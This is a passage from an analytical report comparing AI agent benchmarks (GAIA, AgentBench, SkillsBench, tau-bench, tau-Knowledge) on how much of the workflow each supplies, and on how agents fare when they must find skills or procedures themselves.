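GAIA's grader compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and does not assess how the agent got there. Mialon and colleagues explain that different paths can lead to the right answer and that they know of no simple way to grade them.

One GAIA question asks for the city where certain moth specimens from Vietnam, mentioned in a 2010 paper, are kept. GPT-4 searched the web, found a catalogue whose title named the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg, and answered "Saint Petersburg", which got full credit. That seems a reasonable way to answer questions like this, since a librarian might well have done the same.

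Agents reach the same result through different sequences of steps. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA reports how consistent 15 agents are over repeated runs, on scales from 0 to 1. The most accurate agent scored 0.84 for getting the same outcome each time, but only 0.61 for taking its steps in the same order. The size of the gap means little because the two scales measure different things, but a grader that required one sequence of steps would fail many good runs.

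Grading by answer alone can also give credit for facts the model already knew. GPT-4 without any tools answered some of the questions for which the annotators had used a web browser, and Mialon and colleagues attribute this mostly to memory. A correct answer from memory does not show whether the agent could have planned the search.

The agent can also recover easily from a wrong turn in GAIA. It never has to do anything on a website beyond clicking, so it doesn't post, upload or book anything. If it tries an unsuitable source first, it can go back and try another without lowering its score. At the bank in τ-Knowledge, a wrong choice can change the customer's account, so *w*, the chance of success after a wrong choice, is probably much higher in GAIA.

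### Tools picked by hand

In 2023, ChatGPT users who wanted GPT-4 to use tools had to choose in advance either a mode that could run code and read files or up to three third-party plugins. Mialon and colleagues chose for each GAIA question based on their best guess about what it would require. They therefore call GPT-4's score with plugins an "oracle" estimate of what the model could do if it had stable plugins and selected them automatically.

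With tools picked by hand, GPT-4 correctly answered 30.3% of the Level 1 questions, 9.7% at Level 2 and none at Level 3, or about 15% overall. AutoGPT, a program in which GPT-4 selects its own tools, scored 14.4%, 0.4% and zero at the same levels.

Poor tool choice may explain some of this large gap, but we can't tell how much from the experiment, because the two set-ups differed in more than who picked the tools. At Level 2, AutoGPT scored below the 2.6% that GPT-4 got without tools, and Mialon and colleagues suspect that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were part of the reason.

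### GAIA scores in late 2026

Agents have now caught up with the human baseline on GAIA. The official leaderboard, which uses questions whose answers are not public, lists a system that scored 93.36% in June 2026. It scored 97.85%, 91.82% and 87.76% on the three levels, compared with 94%, 92% and 87% for the human annotators. The system combines four models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B. The last model's name suggests that a model now makes the kind of choice that Mialon and colleagues made by hand.

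The leaderboard's maintainers have closed a second ranking, based on the questions with public answers, because it was "no longer informative".

GAIA scores vary a great deal with the software around the model. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page covers models released up to August 2025 and uses 165 public questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24% in Princeton's own agent program and 35.76% in another with the same reasoning setting. An agent program can supply part of the workflow, as Agentless does for SWE-bench, but programs also differ in the quality of their browsers and file readers, and a total score doesn't show how much each of these affects the result.

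A company that reads "93%" should therefore ask whether its own requests are as precise as GAIA's and whether it would run the same software.

### AgentBench's eight environments

AgentBench appeared a few months before GAIA. Mialon and colleagues argued that because AgentBench uses closed environments, it might measure how well an assistant has learned to use particular tools rather than how well it gets results in the real world.

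*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight such environments. Three involve code: a Linux operating system, a database and a knowledge graph (a large store of facts about people, places and things). Three are games: a card game, lateral thinking puzzles and a simulated household. The other two are a simulated shopping site, where the agent buys products, and recorded web pages, where it carries out tasks. GPT-4 had the highest score in six of the eight.

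Every environment has its own prompt, which gives the agent's role, the actions it may take and the format for its replies. An agent with a database prompt therefore doesn't have to recognize that it has a database task. Environments differ in how much more their prompts specify.

**Operating system.** The prompt instructs the agent to think and then "take exact one of the three actions". "Bash" runs commands, "finish" ends a task that changes something on the computer, and "answer" submits the answer to a question. In the worked example that follows, an agent counts the files in the /etc directory. It lists the files, but the list is too long to display in full, so it counts them with a command and answers 220.

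The example mainly shows the format and a way to deal with long output. It helps more with some of the benchmark's tasks, such as counting the non-empty directories in /etc, which is almost the same job as the example. It is little help with another task, making files read-only except for the user's own. GPT-4 completed 42.4% of the tasks in this environment.

In Liu and colleagues' printed example from AgentBench's database environment, the question comes with the table's name and column headings. The agent has to write a query, read any error messages and correct its mistakes. It doesn't have to find the right table, which could be much of the work in a company with hundreds of them. Across all 27 models, 53.3% of the database runs ended because the model broke the format rules, so the average score reflects the ability to follow instructions more than the ability to choose a method.

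**Knowledge graph.** Liu and colleagues took existing questions about Freebase, a graph with more than 45 million entities (the people, places and things it describes). They kept only questions whose known solution requires at least five tool calls, which left 1,663. They also give the agent a list of the entities that the question mentions, so that the model can concentrate on long-term planning. In the worked example, the question is who designed a certain kind of rocket engine, and the prompt lists "Gas-generator cycle" and "Kerosene". The list settles part of the third stage, filling in the details, which can be difficult when several entities have similar names.

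Liu and colleagues write that "the LLM determines the workflow entirely by itself". The agent does choose its own sequence of calls from seven tools, but the prompt sets some rules about their order. For example, the agent must list an entity's relations before it follows one. The worked example also shows a whole solution, which finds the engines with the right cycle, then those with the right fuel, keeps the ones in both sets and looks up their designer. An agent can reuse this pattern for any question that combines two conditions in the same way. Liu and colleagues added the example because models without it produced almost nothing relevant.

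The minimum of five calls makes the tasks longer, but the agent still doesn't have to decide what kind of task it has, because every task is a question with an answer in the graph.

### Prompts that contain a procedure

The household environment comes closest to supplying the workflow. Its tasks fall into six categories, such as "pick and place", "pick clean then place" and "pick heat then place". For each task, Liu and colleagues put a complete successful run from the same category into the prompt, so they have already identified the kind of task and chosen a procedure for it. An agent that has to clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop starts with an example of cleaning something and putting it somewhere.

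Even so, the tasks were hard for most models in 2023. GPT-4 completed 78% of them and GPT-3.5 only 16%, though both had the matching example. Liu and colleagues print both models' attempts at the soap task. GPT-4 searched the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, then found the soap on the countertop. GPT-3.5 began with a similar plan but kept returning to the same cabinet. The two runs differed in execution, which shows that a test can supply most of the procedure and still separate good agents from bad ones.

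GPT-4 gave up and reported that there was no soap in the room before it had looked on the countertop. The simulator responded that nothing had happened, so GPT-4 kept looking. Liu and colleagues had used only solvable tasks, so giving up was always a mistake, and the simulator had no way to accept it. In a real house, giving up could be right, because the soap may have run out.

The shopping prompt also contains a procedure. In its worked example, the agent has to buy a bottle of perfume of a given size for less than $100. It types a description into the search bar, clicks on a product, selects the size and clicks "Buy Now". Liu and colleagues write that the example "precisely outlines a shopping process template", and that an agent can get a satisfactory score just by following it.

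They support this by comparing Llama 2, a general model, with Code Llama, a version of it trained further on code. With 13 billion parameters, Code Llama scored 43.8 in shopping and Llama 2 scored 25.3. In the card game, where the prompt explains the rules but offers no strategy, Code Llama scored zero and Llama 2 scored 26.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code makes a model better at following a set procedure and perhaps worse at thinking without one. The card game had only 20 test matches, so its scores are rough, but the 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. If the explanation is right, a high shopping score is poor evidence that an agent could have come up with the procedure itself.

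AgentBench also supplies the workflow for web browsing, though less obviously, because it grades one step at a time. The tasks come from recordings of people using websites. For each step, the prompt lists the person's actions so far and a few page elements to choose from. An agent that chooses wrongly still begins the next step on the correct path. GPT-4 got 29% of the steps right, and Liu and colleagues report that even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

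At each step, the agent can choose "None of the above" if the page doesn't contain the right element. Choosing it correctly is a limited form of recognizing that no procedure applies, because the agent only has to reject a few buttons or links and the user's request is always valid.

### Finding out what to ask

The lateral thinking puzzles are a partial exception. The agent gets a short, strange story and must work out what happened by asking questions that a host answers with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". In one solution, people count the stairs in an abandoned building at night and find the next day that it has no stairs. The score is the share of the solution's key points that the agent guesses.

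In AgentBench's lateral thinking puzzles, the agent starts without the important information, and the prompt doesn't indicate which questions to ask. The agent has to form a theory, test it and drop it if the answers don't fit, much as support staff do when a customer's complaint makes no sense. GPT-4 scored 16.6, its lowest result in the eight environments. Across all models, 82.5% of games ended because the model ran out of turns or began to repeat itself.

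But the agent doesn't have to decide whether to ask questions, since the game consists only of asking them. It also can't stop early, because the rules forbid it to "give up on reasoning". A bank's agent has to judge when it knows enough to act and when to pass the customer on to a colleague. The scores are also uncertain, because GPT-3.5 played the host and judged the guesses, and Liu and colleagues found it more lenient than human judges.

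The current edition of AgentBench leaves out the puzzles and the card game, the two environments whose prompts came with the least guidance on how to succeed. THUDM introduced this version on its *AgentBench* page in October 2025, with five environments: the operating system, the database, the knowledge graph, the household and the shopping site.

### When training supplies the procedure

An agent can also learn a workflow in training, in which case the prompt doesn't need to contain it. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the five environments in the new edition using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The average score of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 37.2% to 70.4% with this training. GPT-5, a far stronger model in general, averaged 52.2% without special training.

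Little of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a separate test of tool use, the same Qwen model's score rose only from 59.9% to 61.4%. The researchers also trained a smaller model on one environment at a time. It scored 73.9% on the database and 0.2% in the household after training on the database alone, and 89.7% in the household and 15.9% in shopping after training on the household alone.

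These results support Mialon and colleagues' worry that an agent can score well in a closed environment because it has learned that environment. The scores are still meaningful. A company could train a model on its own procedures, and the score would be a fair guide to how well the model carries them out, though not to how it handles unfamiliar kinds of requests.

Zhang and colleagues mention giving a worked example to one small model in the new edition because it couldn't otherwise produce valid tool calls, which implies that the other models had none. GPT-5 scored 65.4% on the household tasks, below the 78% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 with a matching example. The way agents enter their actions had also changed, so the lower score can't be attributed to the missing example.

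### The three benchmarks compared

The table shows how much of each of the five stages the three benchmarks settle before the agent starts.

| Stage | SWE-bench | GAIA | AgentBench (first edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the kind of case | Supplied: every report calls for a code change | Supplied: every task is a question with one short answer | Supplied: each environment has its own prompt |
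| Choose the procedure, or see that none applies | Partly supplied: the agent must edit code, but decides how to find and repair the fault | Partly supplied: the wording often suggests an order, but the agent picks sources and tools | Varies: largely supplied in the household and in shopping, mostly left open in the card game and the puzzles |
| Fill in the details | Partly supplied: the agent has the right version of the code, but must find the place to edit | Largely supplied: dates, rounding and format, and often the source | Partly supplied: for example, the entities in the knowledge graph and the column headings in the database |
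| Execute the steps | Left open | Left open | Left open, within a set of permitted actions |
| Check the result | Left open: the agent can run existing tests but not the hidden ones | Left open | Partly supplied: most environments respond to each action, for instance with an error message |

None of the three supplies a full workflow, although the shopping task comes close. Even in the household task, where the prompt contains a matching example, the agent has to find the objects and adapt the steps to a different room.

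All three benchmarks fix the type of work, and every user request has a solution, except in tasks that are broken by accident. An agent therefore loses no points if it never declines a request or asks what the user meant. The scores give almost no information about how an agent handles requests that it should decline or clarify, which are the hard cases for a bank or a support desk.

None of the standard scores separately measures how well an agent chooses a workflow within a type of work. Each score comes from a single condition, and a failure can come from any of the five stages. AgentBench records how each run ended, but its categories are an invalid format, an invalid action, too much text, too many turns, and "completed", which includes both right and wrong answers. A run in which the agent carried out the wrong procedure perfectly would count as completed.

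The household tasks would be a good place to start measuring the agent's choice of workflow directly. A tester could run them once with the matching example and once with examples from all six categories, so that in the second run the agent has to work out which one fits.

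## Agents that must pick their own instructions from a library

Researchers have already made this kind of comparison with skills, which are packages of instructions. In some runs they gave the model the right skills for the task, and in others it had to pick them from a library.

### How a skill reaches the agent

A skill is a folder that contains a text file called SKILL.md. The file begins with the skill's name and a short description, and the instructions follow. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. (Researchers use the word for other things too. Yubo Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, distinguishes six meanings, one of which is a small set of extra model weights.)

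As Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SKILL-USE*, the agent at first sees only each skill's name, description and location. If it judges that a skill applies, it opens the file, reads the procedure and follows it. Developers call this "progressive disclosure", and it is meant to save space, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The drawback is that the agent has to decide whether a skill applies, and which one, from descriptions of a sentence or two, before it has read any of the procedures.

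The number of skills to choose from is also growing. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026. The larger figure counts some skills more than once because several sites list them. Many are poor, and the average skill scored 6.2 out of 12 on the paper's measure of quality.

### What the right skills are worth

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task comes with skills that an expert selected or wrote, and a program grades the result. Li and colleagues ran every task with and without the skills, using 18 combinations of a model and an agent program. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenHands, went from 51.5%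 to 67.3%.

In one task, the agent has to analyze a hedge fund's holdings from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. None of the combinations could do this without skills. The pass rate was 68.5% with skills covering where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters.

Skills helped most in natural science, where the average rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, and much less in software engineering (37.6% to 49.2%) and mathematics (45.7% to 55.4%). Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more of the usual procedures in the last two fields. In the formula, this would mean that *w*, the chance of success without the right procedure, is closer to *e*, the chance of success with it.

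The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points, so an agent's best choice is sometimes not to use a relevant skill. In some of these tasks, the skill described an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

Agents in SkillsBench choose whether to open a skill, because the task instructions never name one. But the choice is easy. Apart from any skills that come with the agent program, the agent has only the skills for the current task, and three-quarters of the tasks have three or fewer. Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is "usually not the bottleneck", as we would expect when nearly every available skill is relevant.

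### Searching a library of 34,198 skills

The skills experiment by Liu and colleagues, which supplied some of the numbers for the earlier formula, makes the agent's choice of skills harder in steps. It runs each of 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition and uses a library of 34,198 skills from public repositories. In the table, "tailored" skills are the ones SkillsBench provides for the task.

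| What Claude Opus 4.6 had | Pass rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | |
| The tailored skills, with a free choice of which to load | 51.2% | −4.2 |
| The tailored skills mixed with similar-looking ones, five in total | 43.5% | −7.7 |
| A search of the library, with the tailored skills in it | 40.1% | −3.4 |
| A search of the library, with the tailored skills removed | 38.4% | −1.7 |
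| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 |

The tailored skills raised Claude's score by 20 points, to 55.4%, when it was required to load them. When Claude had to search the library and choose skills itself, its score fell by 15.3 points, to 40.1%, even though the tailored skills were in the library. Removing them lowered the score by only another 1.7 points.

That figure is small because Claude was already failing to use most of the tailored skills before they were removed. If it had found and loaded every one, removing them would have lowered its score by 17 points (from 55.4% to 38.4%). The split of the loss between poor choices and missing skills therefore depends on which one the tester introduces first.

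The formula put *q*, the chance of choosing correctly, at 0.79 when Claude had only the tailored skills to choose from. Adding similar-looking skills lowers it to 0.41, and having to search lowers it to 0.24:

*q* ≈ (40.1 − 35.4) / (55.4 − 35.4) = 0.235

Search was only part of the problem. With the best method that Liu and colleagues tried, the top five results contained 65.5% of the tailored skills on average, yet Claude loaded any skill at all in only 44% of its runs. The largest single drop came before Claude had to search, when the only change was that other skills were provided alongside the tailored ones. The share of runs in which Claude loaded all the tailored skills fell from 49% to 31%.

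Each pass rate comes from 252 attempts, so its standard error is roughly three points. Some of the individual steps could be mostly noise, but a fall of 15.3 points is too large for that.

### The loss differs between models

Liu and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. Kimi lost nothing when it chose among the tailored skills and only 5 points when it had to search (38.5% to 33.5%). It lost far more, 13.7 points, when the tailored skills were removed. Qwen was more like Claude. It lost 14.5 points when it had to choose and search (41.2% to 26.7%), and another 7 when the tailored skills were removed. Against the trend, Qwen scored slightly higher with similar-looking skills mixed in than without them (33.7% compared with 31.6%).

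Kimi's pattern may come from how readily it loads skills. When the agents had to search for skills, Kimi opened one in 70% of its runs and Claude in 44%. An agent that loads skills readily benefits more when the search finds a good one, but is less protected when it finds only poor ones. With the tailored skills removed, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of its runs and still scored higher than it had with no skills, while the other two scored slightly lower than they had with none. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills, although the differences are small.

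Han and colleagues provide better evidence that a skill can do harm. They took 779 runs in which an agent had opened the relevant skill and paired each with a run by the same model on the same task with no skills. They also scored how closely the agent followed the skill, from 0 to 1. Agents that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without the skill, and those that scored higher completed more. Han and colleagues think that a low-scoring agent commits to the skill's tools or format but doesn't follow through, so the result is neither what the skill calls for nor what the agent would have produced by itself. That is plausible, but a run that goes wrong early for another reason would also score badly on both following the skill and completing the task.

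### Larger libraries

Xiaoxiao Li's *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports the earliest of these experiments on library size. Each request matches one invented skill, such as "Calculate Sum", and the model must reply with a single skill from the full list. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

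Li fits the results with this curve, where *N* is the number of skills:

accuracy ≈ *α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)^*γ*)

Here *α* is the accuracy with a small library, *κ* is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and *γ* sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, *α* is about 0.97, *κ* is 91.8 and *γ* is 1.72, so the fitted curve gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. This decline looks more gradual than the "phase transition" Li describes, a sudden collapse past some critical size.

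Similarity between skills may reduce accuracy more than library size does. Li made the 200 skills by writing five versions for each of 40 categories, so a model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20%. In another of Li's experiments, both models chose perfectly among 20 clearly different skills. When Li kept the total at 20 but gave each skill a close competitor, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

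Both models are old, and Li measured only the choice, not whether the agent then finished a task. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) addresses both limitations. The study ran three newer models on 82 SkillsBench tasks, always with the right skills installed, and added up to 1,000 others picked at random. The agents opened 73.6% of the right skills when no others were added and 27.4% when 1,000 were.

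The share of tasks that the agents solved at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. Liu, Chen and Zhang stress that this drop is smaller than the drop in skill loading, because strong agents can often manage without the skill. However, the same models solved 29.2% of the tasks with no skills at all, and only the part above that can be due to skills. By this measure, the benefit of skills fell by 58%, from 22.4 points to 9.4, almost as much as the number of right skills the agents opened, which fell by 63%.

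Claude Opus 4.6 was less affected in a smaller check on 37 tasks. It opened 30.9% of the right skills, down from 81.3%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The skills it skipped may mostly have been ones it didn't need.

Ten random additions did little damage in this experiment, and the average success rate even rose slightly. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, just a handful of similar-looking skills lowered Claude's score by 7.7 points. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Li's finding that similarity causes much of the harm. An agent may find it harder to choose among 50 procedures for different kinds of refund than among 500 unrelated procedures.

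### Opening nothing

When agents fail to open the right skill, they rarely open a wrong one. Most often they open nothing and start work.

Han and colleagues tested this with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, and changed little after that. In almost all the failures with larger libraries, the agent called no skill. Wrong choices stayed at a few percent and mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as one for software architecture.

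Liu, Chen and Zhang found the same with much larger libraries. The share of runs in which the agent opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6% as they added 1,000 skills. When agents did open something, it was usually right: depending on the model, between 76% and 89% of the skills they opened were ones the task called for. (Li's experiment could not have shown this, because the model had to name a skill.)

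The no-skills score is therefore a reasonable stand-in for *w*, since an agent that opens no skills is in the same position as one that has none.

The agents could recognize most of the right skills but often didn't open them. Liu, Chen and Zhang gave the same models the same task and the same list of more than 1,000 skills, and asked them only to say which ones the task needed. GLM-5 picked out 82.5% of the right skills in this test, but opened only 20.9% of them when it also had to do the task. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 80.7% and 40.5%.

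A further test on ten tasks shows that the length of the list doesn't cause the problem. The researchers replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. Agents then opened 63.9% of the right skills, up from 18.6% and not far below the 73.5% they reached with no extra skills. Hiding only the descriptions worked about as well. Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that an agent treats each description as a standing instruction ("use this if such a case comes up"), and that a thousand of these compete with the task for its attention. They present this as an interpretation, since they observed only the agents' behavior.

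Telling the agents to plan their use of skills before they started helped only partly, raising the figure from 18.6% to 44.6%. In one run on a cruise control task, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills but opened only one, and it failed the task.

Han and colleagues also wrote 53 tasks that resemble a skill's subject but don't need its procedure. The models that used skills best on ordinary tasks tended to be the worst at leaving them unopened on these, so agents should not simply open more skills. On the tasks where models disagreed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the needless loading. Many of these tasks were requests for a document on the skill's general topic. The AgentAbstain experiment found a similar separation between agents' ability to act when they should and their ability to hold back when they should not.

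### Skills that come close to the answer

One objection to these results is that the tailored skills contain too much of the solution. If so, part of the gap between the supplied and choice conditions comes from the hints in those skills and is weak evidence about workflow selection.

Liu and colleagues raise this themselves. In one SkillsBench task, the agent has to find the days when certain US rivers flooded, and its three skills together are close to a complete solution. They contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the web address of the official flood thresholds, and code for counting the days a river exceeded them.

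Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting skills that contained a task's file names, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution, and by requiring each skill to be useful for a whole class of problems. But in the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that successful skills often included details such as the exact file format that the grader checks. These tasks gained 67 points on average, which accounts for 7.7 of the 16.6 points that skills added across the whole benchmark.

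More general skills seem to help much less. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested 382 workplace tasks with only 22 skills, so each skill had to serve many tasks. Supplying the right skill raised the rate of complete success by 2.8 points on average, even after Belikova and colleagues had picked the better of two versions. The models answered once and had no tools, which probably limited the gain, since they couldn't run any scripts. Still, the figure is close to the 3 points that Claude gained from general-purpose skills in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

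If the right skill adds 2.8 points and the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.24, as Claude did when it had to search, then the gap from choosing badly is 0.76 × 2.8, or about 2 points, instead of 15.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 15.3 points as the usual loss from having to choose. It doesn't explain the loading rates, though. When a skill is very helpful, an agent loses more by leaving the file closed, but that gives it no reason to leave it closed. A detailed skill isn't always unrealistic, either. A company's own refund procedure should contain exactly the limits and exceptions that decide whether a refund is correct, and a worker who has read it hasn't been given an unfair hint.

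### Narrowing the gap

Models recognize the right skills when choosing is their only task, so the obvious remedy is to make the choice a separate step. Liu, Chen and Zhang had a model read the whole list first and pick up to five skills, then gave the working agent only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. The average run also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 547,000 instead of nearly two million.

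A list of 10,000 skills was too long for a model to read in full, so the researchers used a search program to find candidates and had a model choose among them. The success rate was 50.4%. Any such arrangement fixes the choice at the start, so an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another skill can't get it. Agents may need to choose more than once, as we have already seen with a bank's agent that chose a procedure three times in one conversation.

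Choosing in two stages can help too. When Li had GPT-4o-mini choose a group of similar skills and then a skill within that group, its accuracy on large libraries rose from about 45% to about 84%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63% to 72%.

Attempts to improve the search have had mixed results. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a single search using the task description put 47% of the tailored skills in the top five. Letting the agent write its own queries and look through the results raised this to 65.5% when the search could match meanings, but the figure was only 26.6% when it matched keywords alone. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) reports that using a map of how skills depend on one another did not improve on ordinary ranking.

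Liu and colleagues also let the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent tried the task with them, noted which parts had helped, and wrote new skills for a second attempt. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%, recovering more than half of what it had lost by choosing and searching. Qwen's rose from 26.7% to 30.8%, but Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. Claude's gain seems to depend on having good skills to rewrite, not just on a second try, because the same procedure left its score about where it was (38.4% before, 37.9% after) when the library held no tailored skills.

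Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills for each task and then start again with only those skills. All three scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Often the agent never opened the skills it had written. In another case, a skill contained a confident but false claim that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimeters, and the agent that relied on it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

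Newer models may need less help choosing skills. In tests by Han and colleagues in August 2026, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code program, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each did so in only 32%. The software also matters, since those two models reached 65% and 71%, respectively, in OpenAI's Codex.

For the strongest models, following a skill was a larger problem than opening it. In runs where the skill had been opened, no model met more than 64% of its requirements, weighted by importance. Giving agents the full text from the start made them more likely to use the skill but hardly changed how well they followed it. This supports the formula's assumption that an agent carries out a procedure equally well whether it chose it or was given it.

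These high loading rates may not hold in a large library. Han and colleagues tested at most 30 skills when they varied the library's size. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested 1,000, but the commercial models they used were slightly older (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and all predate GPT-6 Astra.

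## Agents that must find and follow an organisation's procedures

An agent that doesn't open a skill can often rely on what its model learned in training. That rarely works with an organisation's own rules, such as how long a customer must wait for a replacement card, because they are not public. Customer-service benchmarks test whether agents can apply such rules, and they differ in how much of the rulebook the agent has to find.

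### The whole rulebook in view

In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the customer-service software company Sierra, the agent works for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays a customer, who may want to cancel a flight or exchange a delivered item. The agent has the company's whole policy in its prompt and all its tools from the start. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, because many different conversations about the same request should end in the same changes.

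The agent never has to search for a procedure, but it does have to choose one. The airline policy covers bookings, changes, cancellations and refunds, and the agent must work out which rules apply to the customer. Some requests break the rules. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked two language models how many policy rules each of 50 airline tasks would violate. One model's average was 0.38 per task and the other's was 0.60. So τ-bench tests whether an agent will turn a customer down, which SWE-bench and GAIA do not. (It does so imperfectly, since an agent that does nothing passes any task in which the database should stay as it was.)

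In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the airline, retail and later telecom versions, according to Shi and colleagues.

### A bank with 698 documents

Shi and colleagues claim that earlier tests largely provide the tools and procedures in advance. This is accurate for τ-bench if "provide" means that the right procedure is somewhere in the prompt, though the agent still has to recognize it.

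In τ-Knowledge, an agent at a bank has to find the relevant procedure in a collection of 698 documents before it can follow it. The documents are short, at about 280 tokens each, but together they are as long as a thick book. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The longest task takes 33 calls.

The agent has to search for the names of the 51 hidden tools, because each ends in a number it has no realistic chance of guessing, as in "close_debit_card_4721". Once it has found the exact name, it has to unlock the tool before calling it. The bank's instructions forbid unlocking a tool without using it, because that causes problems in the database's logs, so an agent that unlocks tools just to see what they do may fail for that reason alone.

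Shi and colleagues produced the documents by having language models invent a catalogue of accounts and cards with fees, rates and limits, and then turn it into articles. They designed each task around a specific workflow and added whatever policies and tools it required. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each one could be completed from a short list of necessary documents. These lists make the supplied condition possible.

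### The wrong remedy

This search is difficult because a customer's request can lead the agent to the wrong procedure. The customer who has lost a wallet asks for a card to be frozen, but the rules require the agent to cancel it. If the whole policy were in the prompt, as in τ-bench, the agent would at least have the cancellation rule in front of it. At the bank, an obvious search for "freeze card" can lead to genuine instructions for freezing cards, with the name of a tool that works. An agent that follows them will fail the task even though it did exactly what the customer asked.

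To get the case right, the agent also needs the rules for that card, the account's recent transactions and the name of the cancellation tool. It has little reason to look for any of these unless it suspects that the customer has asked for the wrong remedy.

In the longer lost-wallet transcript, when the customer decides that the wallet is gone for good, GPT-5.2 searches for the tier of each checking account, because the replacement rules depend on it. It unlocks four more tools, reads the transactions on both accounts, unfreezes the two debit cards it froze earlier, cancels them and orders one replacement.

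In another task, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under the bank's procedure, the agent first checks the age of the account and looks for open disputes, pending replacement cards and any balance. This customer owes $75 and has to pay it before going further. The agent must then check whether the bank has recently tried to talk the customer out of leaving, ask why the customer wants to close the card and record the reason. The agent should offer a free year to anyone who has had the card for at least two years and objects to the fee. The customer accepts the offer and keeps the card, so an agent that simply closes it as first asked will fail this task too.

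### What finding the documents costs

In the March 2026 paper, the best score was 25.52%, by GPT-5.2, when the agent had to find the necessary documents, and 39.69%, by Claude Opus 4.5, when they were supplied. Because these scores come from different models, the table compares each model's own scores with and without the documents supplied. In the choice condition, the agent searched the documents as files through a command line.

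| Model | Documents supplied | Agent finds documents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.69% | 24.74% | 14.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.34% | 20.62% | 15.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.76% | 22.42% | 11.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.25% | 15.72% | 17.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.73% | 25.52% | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 15.72% | 11.60% | 4.12 |

Every model did worse when it had to find the documents. Successes fell by 38% for Opus, 53% for Gemini 3 Pro and only 22% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore came first when the agents had to search. Four other models scored higher when the documents were supplied, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have picked the wrong model for this bank.

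With no documents at all, Opus scored 2.32%. Using that as *w* in the earlier formula gives:

*q* ≈ (24.74 − 2.32) / (39.69 − 2.32) = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.77 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. Here *q* is roughly the chance that an agent finds the procedure and everything else it needs.

The gap also depends on how the agent searches. With a keyword search engine, Opus scored 17.78% and its gap widened to 22 points, while GPT-5.2's gap was only one point wider than with the command line. GPT-5.2 typically took about three minutes to reply when using the command line, while Opus took 21 seconds. Having to find the documents raised the average cost of a task from $1.05 to $4.36 with Opus and from $0.24 to $2.15 with GPT-5.2.

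Having to search for documents reduces reliability more than average pass rates show. Shi and colleagues ran every task four times and also report the share of tasks that an agent passed every time. Opus passed 26 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts when it was given the documents, but 9 when it had to search for them. Its average pass rate fell by 38%, while the number of tasks it passed every time fell by 65%. Presumably an agent that finds the right page on one attempt may use different search terms on the next and miss it.

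Even so, most of the failures have a cause other than missing documents. Opus failed 75% of attempts without the necessary documents in its prompt and 60% with all of them. Supplying the documents would remove only about a fifth of its failures, and about a tenth of GPT-5.2's.

### Choosing among the right documents

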